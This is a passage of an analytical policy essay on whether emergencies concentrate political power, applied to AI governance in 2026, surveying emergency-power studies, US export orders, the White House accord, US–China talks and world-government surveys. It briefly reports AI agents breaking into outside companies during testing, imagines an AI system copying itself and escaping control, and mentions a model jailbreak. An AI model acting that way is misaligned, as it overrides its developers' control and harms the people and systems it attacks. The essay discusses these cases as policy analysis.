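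*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) compared periods with and without a state of emergency in sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016. It found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode during a state of emergency. If a democracy normally had a 4 per cent chance of eroding in a given year, an emergency would raise it to 7 per cent, so most democracies would come through an emergency undamaged.

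The size of the effect is uncertain. In the first version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney put it at 59 per cent for the same number of countries and the same years. They compared an emergency to a fever, which can be both a symptom of illness and a cause of further damage. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts has good reason to declare an emergency. Suppose 20 of 100 democracies have such leaders, each of whom has a 10 per cent chance of damaging democracy in a given year whether or not there is an emergency. The chance is 2 per cent for each leader of the other 80. If ten leaders in each group declare emergencies, the average risk is 6 per cent in the countries with emergencies and 3 per cent in the others. Emergencies would seem to double the risk even though they caused none of it. Statisticians can adjust for a country's income or past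 coups, but they cannot directly measure what a leader intends.

Counts of formal emergency declarations will also miss some abuses. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the Indian government under Narendra Modi issued so many presidential orders that it was ruling by decree without declaring an emergency. India also has one of the clearest cases of emergency rule being reversed. Indira Gandhi declared an emergency in 1975 and jailed her opponents, but she lost the 1977 election, and the new parliament amended the constitution to make another such emergency harder to declare.

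Emergency powers may not even protect people from the emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies on the misuse of government powers*, studied the emergency rules in national constitutions. They found that the more advantages these rules gave the executive, the more people died in natural disasters of similar severity. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected this, and thought the most plausible explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to increase their power. Another possible explanation is that badly run countries are more likely to write such constitutions. Even so, the result counts against the idea that concentrating power in the executive saves lives.

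### Storms on islands

Storms help to show whether emergencies cause changes in political power or result from them, because leaders cannot create storms. In *Storm Autocracies*, Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu (2022) compared island countries from 1950 to 2020. They chose islands because a large storm can affect most of a small island's people but usually hits only part of a bigger country. They left out the smallest islands and very large ones such as Australia. Of the 47 islands in their data, 35 had at least one storm and 12, including Iceland and Singapore, had none.

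The study measured democracy on a scale from −10 to 10 and allowed for permanent differences between countries, events that affected every country in a given year, and each country's long-term trend. In the year after a major storm, the score fell by about 0.69 points on average, or 3.45 per cent of the 20-point scale. When storms were measured by wind speed, air pressure and path over land, the fall was 4.25 per cent. Storms had no clear effect in landlocked countries or in coastal countries with land borders.

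Rahman and colleagues explained the result as a bargain. A government that fails to help after a storm risks a revolt, so it provides relief, and people tolerate tighter control in return. Their example is Rafael Trujillo, who became president of the Dominican Republic in 1930. Less than a month later, a hurricane killed 2,000 people in the capital. Congress suspended constitutional guarantees and let him do whatever he thought necessary. He organised relief quickly, and by 1934 he had silenced the opposition or driven it underground. Foreign money may help such leaders. Rahman explained in Deakin University's *Disaster aid helps fund rise of 'storm autocrats' in island nations* that donors often tie ordinary development aid to democratic commitments but attach no such conditions to disaster aid.

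The storm study is good evidence that storms make islands less democratic, but the effect is small and depends on the statistical adjustments. Before adjustment, islands had nearly the same average democracy score in years with a storm (4.72) as in years without one (4.68). An average fall of 0.7 points could mean that every island became slightly less democratic, or that one in ten fell by seven points while the rest did not change. The records also have gaps, especially for smaller storms before 1990.

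Other disasters have had mixed effects. *The Shocking Origins of Political Transitions* (Rahman, Anbarci and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study of earthquakes in 160 countries, found two contradictory effects on political change. A ruler can also lose power after a disaster, as the Nicaraguan dictator Anastasio Somoza did in 1979, after earthquakes and floods helped provoke protests against him.

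### Covid-19 and the return of powers

Covid-19 is the nearest thing to a worldwide test, because almost every government faced the same danger within a few months. In *Pandemic backsliding*, Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021) had to decide what counted as a violation, since political scientists had no agreed democratic standards for emergencies. The research came from the V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy. The institute (2020) gave each country 0 to 3 points for each of seven types of violation, then converted the total to a scale from 0 to 1. A government that committed severe violations of two types would score 6 out of 21, or 0.29, the same as one that committed minor violations of six types, though the second may be much less dangerous.

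*An Update on Pandemic Backsliding* (Edgell, Grahn et al., 2020) reported that by June 2020 most democracies had committed only minor violations of democratic standards or none. The most concerning violations were restrictions on the media and on parliaments, and abusive enforcement. A year later, *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt et al., 2021) reported that violations in 144 countries had mostly come early and had since declined. Average levels were highest in the Middle East and North Africa and in the Asia-Pacific region, where they had not fallen much.

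This is evidence against a universal ratchet, though a government can stop abusing a power without giving it up. Whether governments gave up their emergency powers depended a lot on national law and politics. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired after two years, as Parliament had specified. Hungary's government declared a new emergency over the war in Ukraine in May 2022, just before the pandemic emergency was due to end, and went on ruling partly by decree.

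Violations did not seem to save lives. *Worth the Sacrifice?*, by Maerz, Lührmann and colleagues, found no relationship between a country's violations and its Covid-19 death rate. However, a government that controls the media can also hide deaths, which would make repression look more effective than it was.

International law may have provided a modest restraint. Human rights treaties let governments formally suspend, or "derogate from", some obligations in an emergency. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that derogations helped to limit abuse in countries where democracy was not already declining, but did not always do so where it was.

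### When international bodies take emergency powers

International organisations can also exceed their normal powers in a crisis. In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), Christian Kreuder-Sonnen argues that whether they keep or lose these powers depends largely on who makes the more convincing case about proportionality, defenders or critics. A power is proportionate if it is necessary and no harsher than the danger requires. His cases include the UN Security Council after 2001, the World Health Organization (WHO) during the 2003 SARS outbreak and European institutions during the euro crisis.

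The Security Council went furthest in acting directly against individuals. It already had a list of people linked to the Taliban and al-Qaeda, and it greatly expanded this list after the 2001 attacks. Every country had to freeze the assets of the people listed and stop them from travelling, although those people had not seen the evidence or had a hearing. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, spent eleven years on the list before he was removed in 2012. In 2008, the European Union's highest court ruled that the EU could not freeze his money without respecting his basic rights. The Council created an ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests for removal, and in 2011 it made the ombudsperson's recommendations for removal much harder to reject.

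The UN Security Council gave up less of its other new power, which was to make general laws for all states. Its resolutions usually dealt with particular conflicts, but in September 2001 it ordered every state to outlaw the financing of terrorism. That resolution had no end date and remains in force. Governments that wanted stronger police powers had little reason to object.

The WHO had much weaker powers. Its rules covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever when SARS spread in 2003. It still warned people not to travel to Toronto, Hong Kong and parts of China, and it publicly criticised China for withholding information about the outbreak. The outbreak ended within months, and many governments thought the WHO had acted well. In 2005 its members agreed on new rules that let its director-general, after consulting experts, declare an international emergency and make temporary recommendations.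 The recommendations lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them. Countries can ignore them, and many did in early 2020 by restricting travel against the WHO's advice.

European governments turned a temporary power into a permanent one. In 2010 the countries that used the euro set up a three-year fund to lend to members in trouble, and in 2012 they opened a permanent fund to take over its work. In return for loans, borrowers had to cut spending and pass new laws under the supervision of the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund. In July 2015, 61 per cent of Greek voters rejected the lenders' terms in a referendum. About a week later their government accepted another programme with harsh conditions, because refusing would probably have meant leaving the euro. Greece kept its elections and its right to leave the currency, but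 neither gave voters much control over policy while the country depended on the loans.

Kreuder-Sonnen's explanation fits these cases fairly well. Critics of the terrorist lists could point to named people who had been punished without a hearing, while the WHO's defenders could point to an outbreak that had ended. But the critics of the lists also had the support of a court that European governments had to obey, which the critics of the euro loans lacked. The outcome may therefore depend less on argument than on who can refuse to carry out an order. Kreuder-Sonnen studied organisations that had taken emergency powers, so his cases cannot show how often a crisis leaves international bodies with no new power.

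### Who is ready to act

Power usually went to whoever already had the means to act when the crisis began. Presidents and prime ministers command the police and the army. About 90 per cent of the world's constitutions have rules for emergencies, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. The Security Council could already give binding orders, and the European Central Bank could create money. The WHO had only information and the attention of travellers, and it gained just an improved right to advise. The atomic authority Baruch proposed would have had to start from nothing, and it was never created.

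National executives have gained most from crises so far. In an AI catastrophe, the institutions that already exist may matter more than the plans people draw up afterwards. If governments had already set up Trager's standards body, they might respond by letting it send inspectors. If they had set up the treaty council that Scher and colleagues proposed, it might already have inspectors in every large data centre and devices to switch off chips, so it could extend its control within days. This gives people who expect a disaster good reason to build a competent international body early, and people who fear tyranny good reason to examine its emergency powers just as early.

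Leaders tend to lose emergency powers when the danger has a visible end, when the law sets an expiry date and when a court, a parliament or the voters can punish a refusal to give them up. This can still take a long time. Three of the surveillance powers that Congress created or expanded after September 2001 had expiry dates, but Congress kept renewing them until they lapsed in March 2020.

None of these studies covers a shock like a large AI catastrophe. Storms pass and usually leave neighbouring countries able to send help, and Covid-19 gave governments few lasting new means of control. The crises also all occurred in a world without a central authority ready to take power. National executives may have gained the most power only because they alone had police and soldiers. If an AI authority had its own forces, it could gain power in a crisis as presidents do now.

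The national figures give only a rough idea of the possible damage worldwide. Suppose each of 60 democracies has a 4 per cent chance of eroding in a normal year and a 7 per cent chance in an emergency year, and an AI catastrophe puts all of them under emergency rule for five years. About 18 would erode in that time, compared with about 11 over five normal years. That would be a serious loss of freedom even without a world government. The estimate assumes that an emergency caused by AI is no worse than an ordinary one.

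### Three AI catastrophes

A terrorist group might use an AI model to design a disease that kills several million people. Governments would probably respond much as they did to the attacks of 2001. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* proposes that terrorism might damage democracy through emergency powers, a larger apparatus of repression and more hostile politics, and tentatively concludes that the last two are the most likely. Police and intelligence agencies would want to know who uses powerful models and what they ask, and frightened voters might agree. Copies of the model might survive on private computers for years, so the danger would have no clear end and these surveillance powers would be hard to roll back.

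Countries would agree more easily after such an attack than in most other cases. The United States and China both want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, and neither would have to accept limits on its own government. The Security Council could order every state to license AI developers and punish unlicensed ones, as it ordered them to outlaw the financing of terrorism. This would extend current arrangements, but it could still be oppressive, because each government would decide who counted as a dangerous user. A ruler could call his critics dangerous and claim that international law required him to watch them.

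A developer might instead lose control of an AI system that copies itself across many countries and shuts down power grids and hospitals. SARS is the closest comparison in these studies, since it also crossed borders and served no government's interests. Countries would need to share information quickly and perhaps disconnect data centres at the same time. The companies that built the system, the owners of the computers and military cyber units would have the skills to respond, and no international body has comparable means. Governments would probably take over companies or data centres before coordinating with one another.

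Losing control of an AI system is the case in which those best able to respond might lose power, because people would blame them. A company that had just lost control of its system would struggle to argue that it should manage the response, much as Somoza's government failed to benefit from Nicaragua's disasters. If people could stop the catastrophe, it might produce support for a halt on training and an inspectorate to enforce it. Supporters of a treaty are unlikely to get a better opportunity. If the system kept spreading, though, governments might decide that they needed more powerful AI to fight it, and each would want its own. If they failed to stop it, neither a world authority nor current arrangements would survive. The AI incidents of 2026 were too small to show how governments would respond.

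War over AI could begin if one government bombed a rival's data centres because it feared the rival was about to gain a decisive lead. Higgs found that war has produced some of the largest expansions of national power, and each government would have strong reasons to seize chips, draft engineers and keep its research secret. The UN could do little if a permanent member of the Security Council were fighting. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, which uses data on emergency provisions in democracies since 1816, reports clear evidence that strong emergency powers give leaders an incentive to stir up conflict. If that holds for AI, the powers governments took after a terrorist attack could raise the risk of war years later.

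A war without a winner would probably leave states separate, more secretive and more heavily armed. A clear victory is the most likely way for catastrophe to produce a central authority, because the winner could impose one on countries that had never agreed to it. After 1945 the Allies governed Germany directly and gave orders to Japan's existing government, but Japan regained its sovereignty in 1952 and West Germany regained most of its own in 1955. The Allies had reason to leave because the occupations needed many soldiers and officials, and because the United States wanted both countries as allies against the Soviet Union. A victor with AI forces and no remaining rival would have neither reason to leave.

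## What governments have done about advanced AI up to the end of 2026

In 2026 governments faced serious AI incidents for the first time. AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks on their own, broke into outside companies while developers were testing the agents, and some probed government sites. None of this caused mass casualties, but if fear of AI pushes governments towards a central authority, their responses should show some sign of it.

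Authority did move during the year, mostly to the US executive branch. The administration took its most forceful action in June, before the public knew about the break-ins, because officials feared what a model could do.

### Eighteen days in June

At the start of June, American oversight was voluntary. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that lets the federal government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, if their developers agree. He had earlier postponed signing a similar policy because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead (Newsday, 2026).

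Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further and barred the AI company Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. According to Kahn (2026), the ban covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

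Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It said it had seen someone use the method to find a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

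*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) traced the order to a scramble of about 24 hours. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found the jailbreak, and Amazon's chief executive passed their findings to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The government seems to have acted on one company's claims about another. It was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk in March, and some people would call the June order retaliation. Whether or not it was, Rasser argued, even a sound security concern needs a fair procedure to test it, and the government had none.

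The legal basis was export law. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a regulation about military intelligence services in specified countries, including Russia and China, and a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

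Neither provision clearly covers what the department did. The regulation concerns certain countries, while the order applied to foreigners from every country. It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology can count as an export to their home country, but only if it "releases" the technology to them. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

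The government's best reply is that access to a model can leak the technology. In a process called distillation, a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own system on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the same export rules exempt finished programs from the ban on releases to foreigners inside the country, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from a program to its source code. By the same reasoning, a model's answers probably aren't controlled releases just because a rival can train on them. Lawfare, however, thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented.

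A customer of Anthropic sued on 23 June, but the dispute ended through negotiation. On 26 June the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). A month after the suit, Rasser still considered the legal question unsettled.

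The order lasted only 18 days, which seems to count against a ratchet, but it left the government with more influence over how companies release models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quoted a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". On the day of that letter, OpenAI released its newest model to a short list of government-approved partners. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the review framework behind his 2 June order and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Voters and courts will find it hard to make officials give up an informal power whose terms the public does not know.

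### Promises and laws

After the break-ins became public, the main American response was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI).

Under the one-page accord, each company should monitor its models and make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent committee of the company's board should oversee all of this work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the accord does not create a common government auditor or specify a single method of testing. Each company can presumably pick its own auditor, who would then have a reason to avoid losing the client.

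Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting without signing. The accord could still lead to something stronger, since its text allows for its measures to become law later and Trump said he was considering a ten-person committee to oversee AI safety. The Financial Action Task Force also grew from a short text that bound no government.

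The American government therefore responded less forcefully to the more serious incidents. It ordered a shutdown over a disputed jailbreak, but only asked for promises after actual break-ins. This may be partly because the break-ins happened during tests, so there was no single product to withdraw. It may also matter that several leading companies had caused incidents by September, while in June the government was dealing with one company that it already distrusted.

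American states have gone further than Congress in making binding rules. California's law on the most advanced models took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. But a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would create a national framework and override state laws on model development for three years, according to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka. That would move authority from the states to the federal government, but not beyond the national level.

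Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Union set these powers and their start date in a law it passed in 2024, so they were not a reaction to the year's incidents.

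These powers make the Commission the strongest AI regulator above the national level. Its authority covers 27 countries that chose to join the Union and can leave it. The law does not apply to military or national security uses, and a developer can avoid it by staying out of the European market. But many companies may prefer to meet European standards everywhere instead of building two versions of a model, and the Commission would then influence products in countries that had no part in writing its rules.

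### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed to talk about AI but did not agree to share control of it. Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met at the White House in September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries would begin a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting by November, and set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but it was unclear which incidents would count as serious or what each side would have to disclose.

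On 10 November, Bessent told an American audience that the US and Chinese governments also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he warned against illusions about their differences and said their interests would not always coincide. VOA noted that he did not say whether the incident channel the two governments had agreed to was operational.

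Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff (2026) reported both accounts, but the specific promise about military decisions comes only from the American one.

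If Bessent described the promise correctly, it goes beyond the understanding Presidents Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the promise would be very hard to verify. An observer watching a drone strike cannot tell whether an officer or a program chose the target, and neither army is likely to let the other's inspectors read its software. Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control predicts this difficulty. Bessent also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, so the government was trying to slow its rival while negotiating with it.

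A working channel for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other would be useful even if they didn't trust each other or allow inspections. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, an explanation from Washington within an hour would make Beijing less likely to treat the break-in as an attack. The channel would give neither government any power over the other, and either could stop answering. It would clearly extend current arrangements, and it could prevent a war that might end them.

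### The United Nations and its competitors

The United Nations has created two bodies for AI, neither of which can give orders. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of experts who report on risks and opportunities. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting open to governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) described the panel's preliminary report, released at that meeting, as evidence of an urgent need for guardrails. The panel's work can make it harder for governments to claim ignorance, but it doesn't oblige them to act.

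In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters tentatively in Shanghai. The Chinese government described it as a way for countries to share technology and align their strategies, rules and technical standards. It would give China more influence over countries that buy Chinese AI systems, but it could not govern the leading American companies unless the United States joined.

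The United States promoted an alternative with fewer rules. On 2 September, ministers from the G20 group of large economies endorsed the Carolina Principles at a meeting in North Carolina. The principles favour existing rules for each sector over new requirements, according to MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation*. They also urge governments not to create new regulators, and China and Russia were among their supporters, according to a Greek report, InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). The principles are the nearest thing to a global consensus on AI in 2026, and they would leave current arrangements mostly unchanged.

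On 21 September the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, in which another group of leaders asked for more. They asked developers to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked members of the United Nations to explore a new institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene governments when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds.

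Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counted 22 leaders who endorsed the call, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Kenya and Türkiye, and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, so at least four of the five countries with a Security Council veto were missing. India did not sign either. The call is not binding and leaves the thresholds and the institution's powers for later negotiation. Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye also belong to the G20. Those governments may see no conflict between avoiding new regulators at home and exploring one at the United Nations, but an international body would need national officials to collect its information and apply its standards.

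Trump rejected international control the next day. In his speech to the General Assembly, he promised not to stifle a technology he considered bigger than the Industrial Revolution and compared people who worry about AI to those who warn about climate change, as The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* recounted. After meeting Xi in September, he argued more strategically that new guardrails might make the United States lose its lead. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI.

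Events could change some of these reasons more easily than others. If Trump doubts that AI is very dangerous, a disaster might persuade him. If he mainly wants to protect the American lead, a disaster might make him hold on to it more tightly, as the hope of keeping a nuclear lead discouraged compromise in 1946. A country losing its lead would have more reason to want rules that bind its rivals. China publicly supports a larger role for international bodies, but it did not sign the leaders' call either.

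Even people who wanted much stricter controls asked national governments to impose them. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) spoke for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. He wanted every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm, ban self-improving systems and exclude rule-breaking companies from its market. If enough large countries did this, they could restrict AI severely without creating an authority above themselves.

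At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a worldwide framework for managing AI risks within a year. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quoted his request for "independent and credible oversight". The summit's call to action concentrated on helping poorer countries. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), it urged governments and investors to put more money into AI in the Global South, and participants proposed that neighbouring countries share pools of chips. Many poorer countries' governments seem to fear being left out of AI at least as much as being governed by an AI authority.

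Guterres steps down at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. The UN's record on cyberattacks suggests that a year is very optimistic. Its first group of government experts met in 2004, and a later group agreed on 11 norms of responsible behaviour in 2015. The norms are still voluntary, and attacks on power grids and hospitals continue.

The United States scheduled the G20 leaders' summit for 14 and 15 December near Miami, according to 1news.az's *U.S. State Department names topics of G20 leaders' summit in Miami* (2026). The ministers had sent the Carolina Principles to the leaders for formal adoption. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* described deregulation as the centre of the summit's financial agenda and AI as one of its three main subjects. Officials also expected Trump and Xi to meet there for the fourth time that year. A stronger agreement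 between the two would matter more for advanced AI than the principles, which mostly call for governments to keep their present methods.

### Where authority moved

The table places the main measures of 2026 on the scale from continuing current arrangements to central authority. It leaves out the UN institution that the leaders proposed because the signatories have not decided who would run it or what it could force others to do.

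| Measure | Scope | Decision | Compulsion | Exit | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June | Two models, for all foreign nationals | The US Commerce Department | Penalties under export law | None for the company, except a lawsuit or a licence | No date; lifted after 18 days |
| White House Accord | Safety controls at six companies | Companies set standards together | None | At any time | Nothing binding to expire |
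| California's law | Safety plans and incident reports | The state legislature | Fines | Developers can stop operating there | Open-ended, unless Congress overrides it |
| EU rules | General-purpose models sold in the EU | The Commission, under EU law | Fines and withdrawal from the market | Developers can leave the market; states can leave the EU | Open-ended |
| US–China dialogue | Risks and serious incidents | Both governments | None | At any time | No end date announced |
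| UN panel and dialogue | Reports and discussion | The General Assembly | None | States can ignore them | As long as the Assembly supports them |

The international measures that cover the most countries have the least power to compel compliance. Binding power remained with national governments and the European Union, which could already make law before the incidents. No state gave an international body the right to inspect a data centre or stop a training run. This evidence clearly favours an extension of current arrangements over a shift to oppressive global governance.

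This also fits the finding from earlier emergencies that power goes to whoever can already act. The Commerce Department had an export law, officials to apply it and a company within its jurisdiction, while the United Nations had a panel of scientists.

A single year without a binding global step, such as 2026, is only weak evidence against a future central authority. Suppose that before 2026 someone gave such an authority a 10 per cent chance of being created. She thought a year like 2026 was 95 per cent likely if current arrangements were going to continue, and 80 per cent likely if a central authority was coming, since most years before its creation would look quiet. After seeing 2026, she should lower her estimate to about 8.6 per cent. Only someone who expected governments to create a world authority at the first serious incident should change their mind by much.

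What governments did in 2026 is also a weak guide to what they would do after a catastrophe. The year's incidents embarrassed companies and alarmed specialists, but most voters lost nothing. The United States offered to put atomic energy under international control only after Hiroshima. Politics could also shift government positions. The November midterm elections altered the American Congress, the next president could reverse Trump's position, and China's government might want binding limits if it felt it was falling behind. The American government has not published the terms on which it reviews new models, so some of the most important facts may still be secret.

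### Global power without a global authority

The June order supports a much less reassuring reading of the same record. Lawfare called its practical effect a "global kill switch". A US official sent a confidential letter, and within hours people everywhere lost a product that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions. About 96 per cent of the world's population lives outside the United States, and almost none of them can vote in its elections. No international body could have done the same. Governments could go on refusing to create a central authority while one of them acquired much of the power that such an authority would have.

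This power had clear limits in 2026. The order gave the United States a veto over the use of certain American products, and it worked because Anthropic was an American company that controlled access to its models and obeyed the law. Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models stayed available, so foreigners who lost access had alternatives. The department could not have switched off a Chinese company's model or one that people had already downloaded to their own computers. It also could not stop another country from building an equally capable system, as a central authority over AI would need to do.

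Those alternatives might not last. If American companies moved far ahead of everyone else, a foreign hospital or bank would have no adequate replacement if Washington cut off its access. The American government could then demand concessions from other countries by threatening to cut off access. This arrangement could become oppressive without anyone having planned a world government. It would score poorly on decision and exit, two of the five measures, even though every country would remain formally independent.

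Other governments see this danger and may try to avoid it. At the Barbados summit, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. If the June order leads more countries to invest in their own models, it will make AI less centralised. But few can afford to train the most advanced systems, and many would have to depend on either an American or a Chinese supplier.

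Congress could make the government's power to block AI models harder to misuse. Rasser wanted a law creating an agency to review advanced models, with published procedures, graduated remedies and recognition of allies' tests. Anthropic also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent legal process. Such a law would protect American companies from arbitrary orders, but it would protect foreigners less because the agency would answer to Congress and American courts.

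Anthropic cut off its American customers in June only because it could not tell them apart from foreign users. This gave the government a reason to end the shutdown quickly, which gave foreign users some accidental protection. If AI companies start to verify their users' nationality, a future order could affect foreigners alone. Few American voters or businesses would then lose anything, so the government could leave the order in place for much longer than 18 days.

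## Surveys, forecasts and exercises

No government offered to put AI under a world authority in 2026, but governments sometimes change policy when enough voters want them to. People who write about world government have tended to assume that the public would never accept one. Supporters see this as an obstacle, and opponents see it as another reason to reject the idea.

### Who wants a world government

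Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, tested that assumption by surveying more than 42,000 people in 17 countries, which together have 54 per cent of the world's population. They surveyed Britain in 2018; Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States in 2019; and Australia, Canada, Colombia, Egypt, France, Hungary, Indonesia, Kenya, South Korea and Turkey in 2021.

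The survey was also an experiment, in which Ghassim and Pauli randomly assigned respondents in each country to groups that read different proposals. One group read about a world government with no further description. Some read that it would be democratic, with elections or other ways for people worldwide to take part. Others read that it would have "the right and the power to deal with global issues" such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. Another group read a version with both features. In 2021, some groups read versions that used the coronavirus pandemic as the example of a global issue. People answered on a six-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with no neutral option.

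| Version of the world government | Support, counting each country equally | Support, weighting countries by population |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Limited to global issues such as Covid-19 | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues such as Covid-19 | 72% | 74% |

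With each country counted equally, describing a world government as democratic and limited to global issues cut strong opposition from 19 per cent with no description to 9 per cent. Many people presumably imagine, as Kant did, something like a dictatorship unless they are told otherwise.

The support was fairly weak, though. Of the 69 per cent who backed the democratic and limited version, 28 points came from people who only "somewhat" supported it and 17 from strong supporters. The question did not say whether the world government would have an army, raise taxes or let a country leave, and it did not mention AI. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would have no elections and would give most countries no vote, so these results give little evidence that people would support it.

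China and India have about two-thirds of the combined population of the 17 countries, so they dominate the population-weighted results. Ghassim and Pauli surveyed 1,263 people in China and 1,034 in India. If they split each country's respondents equally among four versions, about 320 Chinese and 260 Indians saw each one. All had internet access and had signed up to answer surveys, which makes them unusual in a country as poor as India. It is also hard to know how frankly people answer a question about free elections in a country that does not hold them.

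Support tended to be higher in countries that were more populous, poorer, less free or less powerful. People there may expect a world government to give their country more influence or to put pressure on their own rulers. The United States, whose consent matters most for AI, was the exception to the general pattern. Its public was the least willing, and no version won a majority there. About 31 per cent of American respondents gave no answer, compared with 2 per cent across the whole sample.

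The Covid-19 versions come closest to testing Thiel's idea that fear of catastrophe would make people accept a world state. Mentioning the pandemic raised support well above the level for a world government with no description, but mentioning climate change, poverty and peace raised it about as much. This comparison is rough, because only people in the ten countries surveyed in 2021 saw the Covid-19 versions. Everyone in those countries was living through the pandemic, whichever version they read, so the experiment can measure only the effect of mentioning the pandemic, not how much the pandemic itself had already changed people's minds.

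### Strong leaders

A democratic world government would also depend on what its voters wanted. Forethought argued for limiting an AGI project to democracies partly because surveys found 64 per cent approval of rule by a strong leader or the military across 24 countries, but 31 per cent among the project's likely members.

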